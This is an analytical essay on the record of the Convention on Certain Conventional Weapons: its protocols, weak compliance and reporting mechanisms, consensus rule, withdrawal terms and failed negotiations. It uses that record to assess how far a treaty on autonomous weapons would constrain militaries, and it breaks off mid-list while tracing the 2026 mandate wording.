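# What the record of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons suggests about a treaty on autonomous weapons

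## The convention, autonomous weapons and the question of prediction

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons in war, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. Since 2013 its members have also discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules for such weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding.

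According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, the CCW has no inspectors and no penalties, and a state that gives notice to leave stays bound for at least a year. An agreement on autonomous weapons might well look similar, so the CCW's four-decade record could help predict how far such an agreement would constrain militraries that use AI. Any such prediction first needs to separate the different weapons the record covers and the different kinds of success and failure.

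### Why governments made it

In *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Mathews (2001) traces the treaty to the war in Indochina, where the use of tear gas and herbicides drew wide publicity. Concern spread to napalm, landmines, cluster bombs and small-calibre bullets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, had proposed limits on incendiary and delayed-action weapons in 1957, but too few governments supported them. Governments tried again to agree on weapons limits between 1974 and 1977, when they met to extend the Geneva Conventions.

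States divided much as they now do over autonomous weapons. Sweden, Norway, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Egypt and Mexico were among those that wanted to ban high-technology weapons aimed at soldiers. The United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies either opposed this or wanted to move the subject to a disarmament forum. The committee on weapons worked by consensus, so one objection could block a decision, and the committee settled nothing. A separate UN conference took over in 1979 and produced the CCW a year later.

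The convention's proponents were disappointed. According to Mathews, they had sought complete bans on anti-personnel mines and incendiary weapons but got rules on how armies may use them. Jean Pictet, the ICRC's vice-president, had already defended this kind of compromise in 1976, saying he preferred "relatively minor results which meet with general agreements" to dazzling texts that would prove worthless in practice.

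### Two duties behind the rules

International humanitarian law is the law on how wars may be fought, whoever started them. According to the foreword to the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), the CCW is based on two of that law's long-established duties. Armed forces must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and they must not use weapons that inflict excessive injury or suffering on combatants or make their death inevitable.

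The duty towards civilians covers more than deliberate attacks. Under the CCW's amended rules on mines, for example, laying a mine is indiscriminate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty towards combatants is narrower. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier, but not with a projectile designed to leave fragments that a surgeon cannot find.

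Both duties apply to all weapons. States still write treaties about particular weapons because no recognised authority can decide that a new conventional weapon causes superfluous injury, according to Sandoz (2010) in *Convention of 10 October 1980 on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, an introduction for the UN's law library. Each state judges its own weapons, so a treaty that names a weapon replaces the state's own judgement of it. States also disagree about the need for a specific treaty in the talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough.

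### A general treaty with optional protocols

The CCW itself bans no weapon. It contains general provisions, and the actual rules sit in protocols, each on one kind of weapon. Mathews explains that negotiators chose this design once they saw that they would agree on only a few weapons, and wanted to be able to add others later. There are now five protocols:

- Protocol I (1980) prohibits weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body.
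- Protocol II (1980, amended in 1996) restricts landmines, booby-traps and similar devices, and in its amended form bans anti-personnel mines that common detectors cannot find.
- Protocol III (1980) prohibits attacking civilians with incendiary weapons and limits the use of such weapons against military targets among civilians.
- Protocol IV (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.
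- Protocol V (2003) obliges parties to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions after the fighting, and to record what they fired so that others can find it.

A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and may accept more at any time. Each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. Any party can propose a new protocol, a majority of parties (at least eighteen) can call a conference on it, and the protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. In practice, every party must agree to the text. A government can therefore hold out for weaker wording and then decline to be bound by the result, as Sandoz reports some did.

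The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' March 2025 membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, lists 128 parties to the convention. Protocol I has 121 parties, amended Protocol II 107, Protocol III 117, Protocol IV 111 and Protocol V 99. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are all parties to the convention, as are India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. Iran, North Korea, Syria, Ethiopia and Myanmar are not parties. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed in 1981 or 1982 but never ratified.

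That is broad membership for a treaty on weapons, but it came late. Mathews counts only 29 parties at the end of 1991 and 56 at the end of 1995, by which time landmines had become a public cause. Parties also choose which protocols to accept. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* shows that the United States joined in 1995 with two of the three original protocols and accepted the one on incendiary weapons only in January 2009. Israel has accepted two of the original three. South Korea and Türkiye have accepted one, so they must have reached the minimum of two with later texts. The original treaty applied only to wars between states. A 2001 amendment, which 90 parties have accepted, extends it to civil wars for those parties.

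### Using a weapon and possessing one

Most CCW rules limit how a military may use a weapon in battle. Disarmament treaties go further and forbid making or holding the weapon at all. Sandoz describes how governments deliberately kept the two approaches separate in the 1970s. They sent nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to disarmament talks, on the grounds that a ban on using them could not be separated from questions of manufacture, possession and destruction. They kept conventional weapons under the law of war.

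The protocol on blinding lasers forbids transferring the weapons as well as using them. The Arms Control Association notes that it does not forbid developing or stockpiling them. The 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, forbids production and requires its members to destroy their stocks.

The difference matters a great deal for checking compliance. Sandoz argues that because Protocol II permits some uses of mines, production and sale remain legal, and it is very hard to establish afterwards whether an army used its mines within the rules. A warehouse full of detectable mines is not a violation. A rule only on the use of autonomous weapons would have the same gap. An army could buy drones that can attack on their own, train with them and store thousands of them, and it would break the rule only when it launched one in a forbidden way.

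### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is the CCW body that works on this subject. It is open to all parties, decides by consensus, and has met since 2017, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Between 2024 and 2026 its chair repeatedly revised a draft of possible elements of an agreement, known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The wording was provisional, on the usual understanding that no part has consensus until the whole text does.

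An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, for example, circles over an area, searches for radar signals of the kinds stored in its memory, and dives into the transmitter.

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides on the attack. One example is the Israeli military's Gospel, which has recommended targets in Gaza for human analysts to review.

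These two are easy to tell apart, but much military technology falls somewhere between them, so governments dispute where to draw the line. For example, software might propose a target, an officer might have twenty seconds to approve it, and a missile might then find its own way there. A person has formally made the decision, but it is unclear how much that decision amounts to, and whether a treaty would cover the system depends on a few words in its text.

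"Identify" is one of them. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records that the chair put the word back into the draft and added a subparagraph to address the worry that it would narrow the definition. The worry was probably that if a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition, a government could say that a weapon which receives its targets from separate software does not identify anything and so falls outside it.

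Governments also argued over whether to define a system by its purpose or by its abilities. At the Group's closing session in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the working definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the Group had considered but not adopted wordings based on design purpose or primary function. The choice can affect which weapons are covered. A gun that its crew normally fires by hand but can switch to an automatic mode counts under a test of capability, but its owner could plausibly argue that it does not count under a test of purpose.

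The chair distinguished two further cases. In the first, the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation. In the second, they give the system a category of targets and it determines which objects to attack. The definition still covers this second kind of system, which seems to include a Harpy sent to hunt any radar of a listed type.

Türkiye then stated for the record that it considered the definition descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings, and that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments could join the same text with quite different weapons in mind.

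### Four questions instead of one

"Would a treaty constrain militaries?" runs together four questions, and evidence that settles one of them can be silent on the rest:

1. Which states would join?
2. How much would the rules require of them?
3. Would the parties obey?
4. Would obedience last in war?

The answers can conflict, because weak rules attract members but strict rules may drive away the states whose weapons matter most. In November 2026, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gave a count that bears only partly on the first question. Supporting an instrument is easier than ratifying one, and the total does not show how many leading producers are among the 98. Türkiye, for one, told the Group that its work should not become a step towards binding rules.

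Compliance in war is a separate question because a government can lose much more by obeying a rule in war than in peacetime. In peacetime it gives up an option, but if it is losing a battle, keeping the rule may mean defeat and the deaths of its soldiers. Compliance in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of compliance in war.

The landmine rules of the 1980s show why it helps to separate the questions. Anti-personnel mines did enormous damage in that decade, and Mathews judges the CCW clearly ineffective at reducing it. He attributes this to the small number of states that had accepted the treaty, widespread disregard for its rules, its restriction to international wars, and the lack of any monitoring, rather than to the provisions themselves. He adds that mines had become cheaper and easier to get. These failures have different remedies. More members would not have helped in civil wars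 that the treaty did not cover, and inspectors could have done little about states that never joined. Mathews does not try to measure how much each cause contributed, so his informed diagnosis cannot show which remedy would have saved the most people.

### Few violations and much constraint

Here, a treaty constrains a military if it makes the military build, buy or do something different from what it would have done without the treaty. Counting violations does not measure that difference.

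Suppose an army that would have laid 10,000 undetectable mines lays only 1,000 because of a treaty banning them. It has violated the treaty 1,000 times, but the treaty has prevented 9,000 mines from being laid. A second army never wanted such mines and lays none, so it commits no violations, but the treaty has not affected its behavior. Someone who judged the treaty's effect by counting violations would conclude that it had more effect on the second army, when it affected only the first.

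Protocol I is probably close to the second case. Sandoz calls it a protocol of minor importance, because armies make little use of the projectiles it forbids. When compliance is high because states accept only rules they already meant to follow, that is a selection effect. Optional protocols make this more likely, since each government can choose the rules that restrict it least. Still, a record without violations does not prove that a rule had no effect, because the prohibition might have stopped a military from ever taking an interest in the weapon.

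A treaty can also have few recorded violations because its rules did not cover the conduct. In the 1980s, a state outside the CCW could lay mines without violating it, and so could a party to the treaty in a civil war. Violations could therefore be few even when casualties were very high.

Evidence that a treaty constrained a state has to show that the state changed course, such as by cancelling a programme, redesigning a weapon or ordering commanders to stop doing something they wanted to do. The amended mine protocol, for example, requires anti-personnel mines to give a detector the same signal as at least eight grams of iron. If an army that preferred plastic mines added metal to them because of that rule, the treaty constrained it, even if it still laid every mine it had planned.

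## What the treaty text says about checking, disputes and withdrawal

The CCW is usually described as having no inspectors and no penalties, and as letting a state leave with a year's notice. That is mostly accurate, and the Arms Control Association says the treaty also has no formal process for resolving compliance concerns. But since 1996 the parties have taken on duties to consult one another and to report on themselves, and a state that is at war when its year of notice ends cannot withdraw until the war is over.

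The 1980 text, which the ICRC reprints, has eleven articles, none of which deals with verification. Article 6 obliges a party to spread knowledge of the convention, especially through military training. Mathews points out that it does not require a party to write the rules into its field manuals or to punish soldiers who break them. Governments had already accepted both kinds of duty in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so the negotiators had a model.

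### The committee that failed in 1980

In a document dated 9 October 1980, the day before the conference adopted the convention, Belgium, Canada, France, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany proposed an article creating a Consultative Committee of Experts. According to Italy's declaration in the UN Treaty Collection, the committee would have verified alleged facts that might amount to violations. If one party had accused another of dropping napalm on a town, for example, the experts could have tried to find out whether it had happened. Mathews records that the proposal failed to win consensus but does not name the objectors.

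When China signed the convention in 1981, it complained that the lack of supervision or verification weakened the treaty's binding force. France also regretted this lack and reserved the right to propose remedies. The United States said it had strongly supported special procedures on compliance and might propose more.

Regret is easy to express once a proposal has failed, and none of these governments ever secured such a committee. Still, the missing article is poor evidence that the great military powers all refused outside checks on conventional weapons. It shows that at least one government refused, which was enough to block the article under the consensus rule.

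### Where the consensus rule comes from

The convention does not contain the word "consensus". Article 8 allows a conference of states to agree on new protocols, "which shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The negotiators of 1980 worked by consensus, so their successors have done the same. Mathews notes that consensus was not the only option at the time. The conference that extended the Geneva Conventions in the 1970s needed consensus only on weapons questions and could settle other matters by a two-thirds majority.

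Each conference also adopts rules of procedure. In 2006 the parties adopted the rules of their first two review conferences with little change, according to United Nations minutes of the opening meeting. The United Nations' *Report of the Third Review Conference* (2006) records that the president, the French ambassador François Rivasseau, then made a statement about Rule 34, affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote".

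That statement describes a custom, which a determined majority could in theory try to break. The Group of Governmental Experts has less freedom to do so because its mandate, quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), requires consensus.

Article 8 also lets every state attend and participate fully in a conference on a new protocol, so a government that never joined the CCW may be able to object to the text. Only the parties to an existing protocol decide on amendments to it. A party that feared inspection could block an amendment adding inspectors, or let it pass and decline to be bound by it.

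### Reports and penalties under the mine protocol

In 1996 the parties filled some of the gaps, but only for mines. The amended mine protocol, printed in the United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*, has two articles that go well beyond the 1980 text.

Article 13 provides for an annual conference and requires the parties to report each year on training and public information, mine clearance, steps taken to meet the protocol's technical requirements, legislation, and technical cooperation. Under Article 14, on violations, each party must give its forces instructions and train them to follow the rules. It must also act to prevent violations by people, or on territory, under its control. This includes criminal penalties for anyone who wilfully kills or seriously injures civilians in an armed conflict in violation of the protocol.

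The duty to punish does not cover a soldier who lays a forbidden undetectable mine if the mine hurts nobody or hurts only enemy soldiers. A state may punish more than the treaty requires, but the prosecutor will often work for the same government as the soldier.

Article 14 also obliges parties to consult each other about problems in applying the mines protocol, whether directly, through the UN Secretary-General or through "other appropriate international procedures". This gives parties a process for compliance disputes, but it is limited to consultation. Protocol V, on unexploded munitions, has a similar duty to consult, and its conferences consider national reports (United Nations, 2025).

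The reporting system works reasonably well at getting states to file. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025) records that 68 of the mine protocol's 107 parties sent reports for the November 2025 conference. Russia and Ukraine both filed in March, while at war with each other. But the standard forms have no heading for where a state's forces laid mines that year, or for complaints about them, although a government could volunteer this information under "other relevant matters". South Korea filed a report but did not make it available to the other parties.

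Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Lebanon, Mali and Niger filed no report, but neither did Malta or Slovenia, so a missing report is very weak evidence about whether a country is laying forbidden mines. A complete report is little better, because a government can have exemplary legislation and training courses while its army ignores both.

Parties are supposed to question each other about all this at the annual conference. In 2025 they could not agree on its agenda or confirm its rules of procedure. They held a single plenary meeting, adopted a final document and made arrangements for the following year.

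### The compliance mechanism of 2006

Governments had raised the idea of a mechanism for the whole convention in the original negotiations and at the review conferences of 1995–96 and 2001. Before the 2006 conference, a chair proposed in a United Nations working paper that a new article be added to the treaty. The chair concluded from the UN Legal Counsel's opinion that an amendment seemed the most appropriate route. The parties instead chose a conference decision, which needs no ratification and leaves the treaty unchanged. Under the draft, the decision would apply to every party as soon as the conference adopted it.

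That choice probably explains why two otherwise reliable sources contradict each other. The Arms Control Association states that the parties have been unable to agree to start negotiating a compliance mechanism, while UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism* describes one that they established in 2006.

UNODA is right that the compliance mechanism exists. The official conference report records the adoption of the Decision on a Compliance Mechanism on 17 November 2006, and UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration and Agrees* (2006) also announced the adoption. India's delegate welcomed the new mechanism at the closing meeting, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008). The Arms Control Association's sentence can still be true if it refers to a mechanism written into the treaty, or it may be out of date.

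Under the decision, parties undertake to consult each other about compliance concerns and to report on much the same topics as under the mine protocol, minus mine clearance. They can also draw on a pool of experts. The United Nations' *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006) sets out how the pool was meant to work:

- Each party may nominate one expert for the field of each protocol.
- A party may ask for help with concerns about "its own legal obligations".
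- The Secretary-General chooses the experts in consultation with that party.
- The party pays for the work, unless donors do, and receives the report. Other parties may ask for a copy.

If one party believes that another is laying mines that detectors cannot find, it can write to the other government, go through the Secretary-General, or raise the matter at an annual meeting. Under the draft, only the accused government can invite the experts, and a government that is breaking the rules on purpose has no reason to. The pool might be useful to a well-meaning state that is unsure whether its new mine meets the technical requirements, but it falls short of the body that the eight governments proposed in 1980, which could check one state's accusation against another.

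The wording also became weaker between the draft and the final decision. The draft allowed consultation through "other appropriate international procedures", the phrase already in the mine protocol. UNODA's account of the adopted decision has "other voluntary international procedures" instead.

A government could argue that a UN fact-finding mission is an appropriate procedure even if the accused state objects, but it could hardly argue that such a mission is voluntary. Parties to the mine protocol therefore have a slightly better legal basis for insisting on an investigation than parties to the convention as a whole. UNODA describes the experts' role as assistance "upon request" with parties' legal obligations. This fits the draft's limit, though the description does not repeat the word "own".

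### Who reports, and whether anyone has called the experts

Participation in compliance reporting has been poor, even though parties are not asked to admit violations. According to United Nations (2024) figures for that year's annual meeting, 41 parties, about a third of the total, had never sent a report since the mechanism began. Another 34 had sent fewer than half of their possible reports, and 49 had sent at least half. Only three, all European, had sent every one.

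The parties have tried to improve reporting. Their Fourth Review Conference set an annual deadline of 31 March and told the chairs of the annual meetings to encourage reporting. The Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva, sends reminders. It has two fixed-term professional posts, according to the United Nations' *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025), and the parties' bills for 2025 totalled about $1.36 million. The unit collects the reports and publishes those whose authors permit it, but does not list checking the reports' accuracy among its tasks.

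It is unclear whether any government has ever called on the experts. The unit's report for the year to September 2025 is detailed enough to include briefings for visiting students, but it mentions no such request. Governments may have made requests in earlier years, and one that doubted its own compliance might well prefer to ask quietly. But if the pool had been important to how the convention works, a report this detailed would probably contain some trace of it.

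Even the yearly discussion of compliance is fragile. The provisional agenda for the November 2025 meeting included an item on the status of implementation and compliance (United Nations, 2025), but three regional groups then reported that they could not find anyone to chair the meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day, with no general debate. Delegates had been due to meet for three days and ended up dealing with administrative and procedural decisions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). Governments could still submit written papers.

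### Disputes over what the rules mean

The CCW names no court or committee to settle legal disagreements. When the United States accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it attached a reservation, a statement limiting what a state agrees to. It kept the right to use these weapons against military targets among civilians where it judged they would cause less harm than the alternatives.

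Sixteen European governments objected to the US reservation in the first week of February 2010, many of them arguing that it defeated the protocol's purpose. Finland and Sweden declared that it had no legal effect between themselves and the United States. Britain accepted it on the basis that it covered only special targets such as biological weapons facilities. The UN Treaty Collection still lists the reservation and the objections together. The United States and its critics are all parties to the protocol but disagree about what it permits, and the CCW has no body to decide the question.

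Some parties have also attached statements that would complicate any investigation. Canada, Israel, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States declared, in different words and for different parts of the treaty, that commanders must be judged on the information they had at the time. This seems fair to the commander, but an investigator who found a burnt-out market would then have to establish what the commander had known before the attack, as well as what the weapon had hit. If a future protocol on autonomous weapons attracted similar statements, the investigator would probably also need to know what the commander had understood about how the software chose its targets.

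### When an opponent has not joined

Article 7 covers wars in which only some of the states fighting have accepted a protocol. If states A, B and C are all at war with one another, and only A and B have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons, A and B must still follow it towards each other. By implication, neither has to follow it towards C unless C accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General.

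Iran is not a party, so in a war between the United States and Iran the protocols would not bind American forces as treaty law unless Iran made such a notification. The general duties of humanitarian law would still apply. A separate clause lets some national liberation movements bring the rules into force, but Israel, Singapore and Türkiye have rejected it, and the United States has rejected part of it.

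This matters for autonomous weapons because, if the leading producers stayed out of a protocol, its members would be free to use the forbidden weapons against those producers' armies. They would still have to be careful about where they used them. A could not lawfully send a forbidden type of drone that hunted for vehicles into an area with forces of both B and C, because it might hit either.

### Leaving the treaty

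Under Article 9, a party may withdraw from (officially, "denounce") a single protocol or the whole convention, which takes it out of every protocol. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, or later if the party is at war when the year ends.

If a government gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January 2027, it remains bound for a year. If the country is at war on 1 January 2028, it stays bound until the armed conflict or occupation has ended and the final release and return of protected people, such as prisoners of war, is complete. If the war ended in June 2030 and the last prisoners returned home in October, the government would be bound until October 2030, almost four years after giving notice. It would also remain responsible for anything it had done before then.

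The extension depends entirely on the government's situation on the day the year runs out. If the same government is at peace on 1 January 2028 and invades a neighbour the next day, the convention does not bind it at any point in that war. Article 9 therefore stops a government from leaving in a hurry because a war is going badly, but not from giving notice a year before a war it plans to start.

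An ordinary civil war would probably delay a state's withdrawal only if that state has accepted the 2001 amendment.

No state seems to have withdrawn from the convention or its first three protocols. The depositary must inform all states of every denunciation, and the UN Treaty Collection shows none for these agreements. This could be a sign of commitment, but the parties may also have had little reason to leave. A government gains almost nothing by withdrawing from a rule that does not restrict what it wants to do. If it wants to break a rule, it can do so in secret, whereas withdrawal requires a public notice and a year's wait.

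The government in the example is legally bound by its promises for every day of the war up to October 2030, but that is not evidence of whether its commanders would keep them. One army may follow a rule that nobody checks because its officers believe in it or fear that the enemy would break it in response, while another may break the same rule in its first week of fighting.

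## What consensus has allowed and blocked since 1980

The CCW adopts rules by consensus, so any one government can block them. The negotiations since 1980 are therefore good evidence of which rules states would sign, but poor evidence of which they would obey. A government can sign a rule it means to ignore, or block one that its army already follows.

### The bargain of 1980

The governments that wanted new rules began with a definite list. In February 1974 Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia proposed bans or restrictions on incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines, fragmentation weapons, small-calibre bullets and flechettes, which are small steel darts. Mathews describes what the proponents wanted by 1980 and what they got:

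| Weapon | What proponents sought | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation weapons | A ban on a range of them | A ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| Anti-personnel mines and booby-traps | A complete ban | Detailed rules on use |
| Incendiary weapons | A complete ban | A ban on using them against civilians |
| Fuel-air explosives and small-calibre bullets | A ban or rules on use | Nothing |

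The complete ban in the right-hand column covers a weapon that armies hardly used, while the mines and napalm they did use stayed legal against soldiers.

A vote might well have produced stronger texts, since the main opponents were the two superpowers and their larger allies. But consensus was not the only reason for the modest result. Some government experts at the meetings in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 thought total bans were out of reach and wanted to work on restrictions instead, the compromise that Pictet defended. Consensus probably weakened the text, but a ban adopted over the objections of the United States and the Soviet Union would have bound neither, so it is much less clear that consensus changed which weapons their armies used.

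### The split over landmines

By the early 1990s, according to estimates that Mathews cites, anti-personnel mines were killing or severely injuring as many as 27,000 people a year, most of them civilians. In 1993, France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The review took 27 months, counting the expert meetings that began in February 1994.

At first, about twenty states wanted the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines completely, and by the end forty did. Several major military powers opposed a ban but were willing to tighten the existing rules. Other governments favoured a ban but saw that it would never get consensus, so they worked on the tighter rules instead. A list of open objections therefore understates the effect of the consensus rule, because it leaves out the proposals that states stopped making because they expected somebody to block them.

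The conference agreed to ban blinding lasers by its deadline of 13 October 1995, but did not finish the mine rules until May 1996, after two more sessions. The amended protocol bans undetectable mines and devices that set off a mine when a detector comes near, and it applies in civil wars as well as international ones. Armies may use long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in areas that they fence, mark and monitor, and may not scatter such mines from a distance.

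The ICRC called the CCW's amended mine protocol "woefully inadequate". It had already launched an international media campaign against landmines, the first in its history. The governments that wanted a ban then negotiated one outside the CCW, the Ottawa Convention of 1997. By the end of June 2001, 117 states had ratified it, compared with 59 for the amended protocol.

Mathews points out that several significant producers, users and exporters of mines stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, which left the CCW protocol as the treaty that could regulate them. The protocol let states that would not accept the Ottawa ban agree to limits on how they used mines. Mathews also traces the Ottawa campaign to disappointment with the CCW's review conference, so the weakness of the CCW's text helped to bring about the stronger treaty.

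### Anti-vehicle mines

The parties next spent five years on anti-vehicle mines, which also endanger civilians and aid workers. The United States, the strongest military power, had been one of the first to propose a protocol on them. The proposals would have made more of these mines detectable and limited how long they stayed active. Ireland wanted to confine the long-lasting ones to areas with a marked perimeter.

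At the review conference of November 2006, the parties could not agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, or even to start negotiating one. The fullest explanation of the opposing view in the United Nations minutes of the closing meeting came from Pakistan, which said that the proposals failed to balance security needs against humanitarian concerns. It also said its own experience showed that anti-vehicle mines did not have to be detectable or self-destructing for mines to be cleared after a war. China wanted a solution that took account of national security, and Russia and Cuba had submitted their own papers. Pakistan denied that a few reluctant countries were to blame, and the minutes do not show that any single state blocked the protocol.

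About twenty states, including the United States and Australia, then declared that they would follow rules of this kind as national policy. India said its practice was already consistent with the declaration, without claiming to have joined them.

The governments most willing to sign a protocol on mines promised to do much the same without one, so the failure to agree on it seems less serious than it first appears. The governments that objected made no such promise, but a protocol would have bound them only if they had accepted it. A binding text would have made the promises harder to drop and might have attracted reluctant states later, but it probably would not have changed much for the armies that most wanted to keep their mines as they were.

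### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small explosives over an area. Some of these fail to explode and can kill people years later. At the same 2006 conference, 27 countries supported a mandate to negotiate rules on cluster munitions, but the parties agreed only to further expert discussions. Paul Hannon of the campaign group Mines Action Canada correctly predicted that the discussions would fail, as those on anti-vehicle mines had, and that the next review conference would adopt no protocol.

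Norway offered to host talks in Oslo instead. The United States said it was disappointed and would negotiate only within the CCW, because that was the only place where the makers and users of cluster munitions sat down with those who wanted to restrict them. The Oslo talks led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, which bans the weapons for its members.

Work on a CCW protocol continued anyway. The draft that reached the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) covers the debate on the conference's last afternoon. France, a member of the Oslo treaty, said the protocol would affect four to five times as much of the world's stocks as that treaty alone. India said it would have had a real effect on states that made and held more than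 85% of the world's cluster munitions. Ukraine said it would have had to give up more than 60% of its 700,000 tons.

Critics feared that the draft would authorise the use of the newer weapons. With hours left, the United States proposed deleting most of the language on use, so that the protocol would regulate other matters, such as stocks. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 governments, including its own, rejected this version because it would allow production to continue and would no longer restrict use. When the president asked whether any party opposed the text, Honduras said it was surprised by the question, since it and 49 others had just opposed it. The conference then dropped the protocol.

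In this case, states that wanted strict rules, including Austria, Mexico and Norway, blocked the protocol, while the United States, India, Israel and Ukraine had been ready to accept it or something close to it. The consensus rule helps whichever side prefers no agreement to the agreement on offer, which is not always the side with the largest arsenals.

The opponents argued that a weaker protocol would make cluster munitions respectable again and undermine the stigma the Oslo treaty had created. France replied that a ceiling on gas emissions does not legitimise pollution up to the ceiling. Israel added that states outside the Oslo treaty had no specific limits on these weapons, so the protocol could hardly be a step backwards for them.

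Which side had the better argument depends partly on whether states would have disposed of the old munitions anyway. By 2011 anything made before 1980 was more than thirty years old, and Ecuador complained that the draft presented the destruction of obsolete weapons already awaiting disposal as an achievement. To the extent that Ecuador was right, the totals were large because governments were offering to give up weapons they no longer wanted. But Ukraine said that compliance would be difficult and expensive, which suggests that at least one large holder would have had to change its plans.

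### Autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons began slowly. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, held an informal meeting of experts each year from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They did not ask the Group to draft anything like rules until 2023, when they requested "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the eventual document would be binding.

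Support for negotiations grew. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The shortened annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the CCW.

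The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates (United Nations, 2026). The ICRC objected that the agreed elements mostly confirm general principles of humanitarian law. A widely supported ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict was dropped from the final version.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted on a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. These figures come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which also compares the proposals for the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva that November, with the final decision:

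| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
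| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. The seven states on the other side thought the parties should settle the remaining disagreements in the negotiations themselves, rather than repeat old discussions first.

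France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Politico reporting cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Most of these governments had less need to object publicly while Russia and the United States were doing so, so it is hard to know how many would have blocked a treaty on their own.

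China's position is harder to interpret. A government may abstain because it would accept a treaty but does not want to press for one, or because it opposes a treaty and is content to let others take the blame.

### How the mandate lost its verbs

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, so the conference had to continue informally. Politico reported that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, though accounts differ on whether it wanted to exclude them or only restrict when they could speak. The ICRC and the campaign groups take part in CCW meetings as observers, so excluding them removes the strongest advocates of a treaty and some of the people who would report which states opposed it.

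The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document records this but does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critic of the outcome follows the wording through the last two days:

- Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
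- By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
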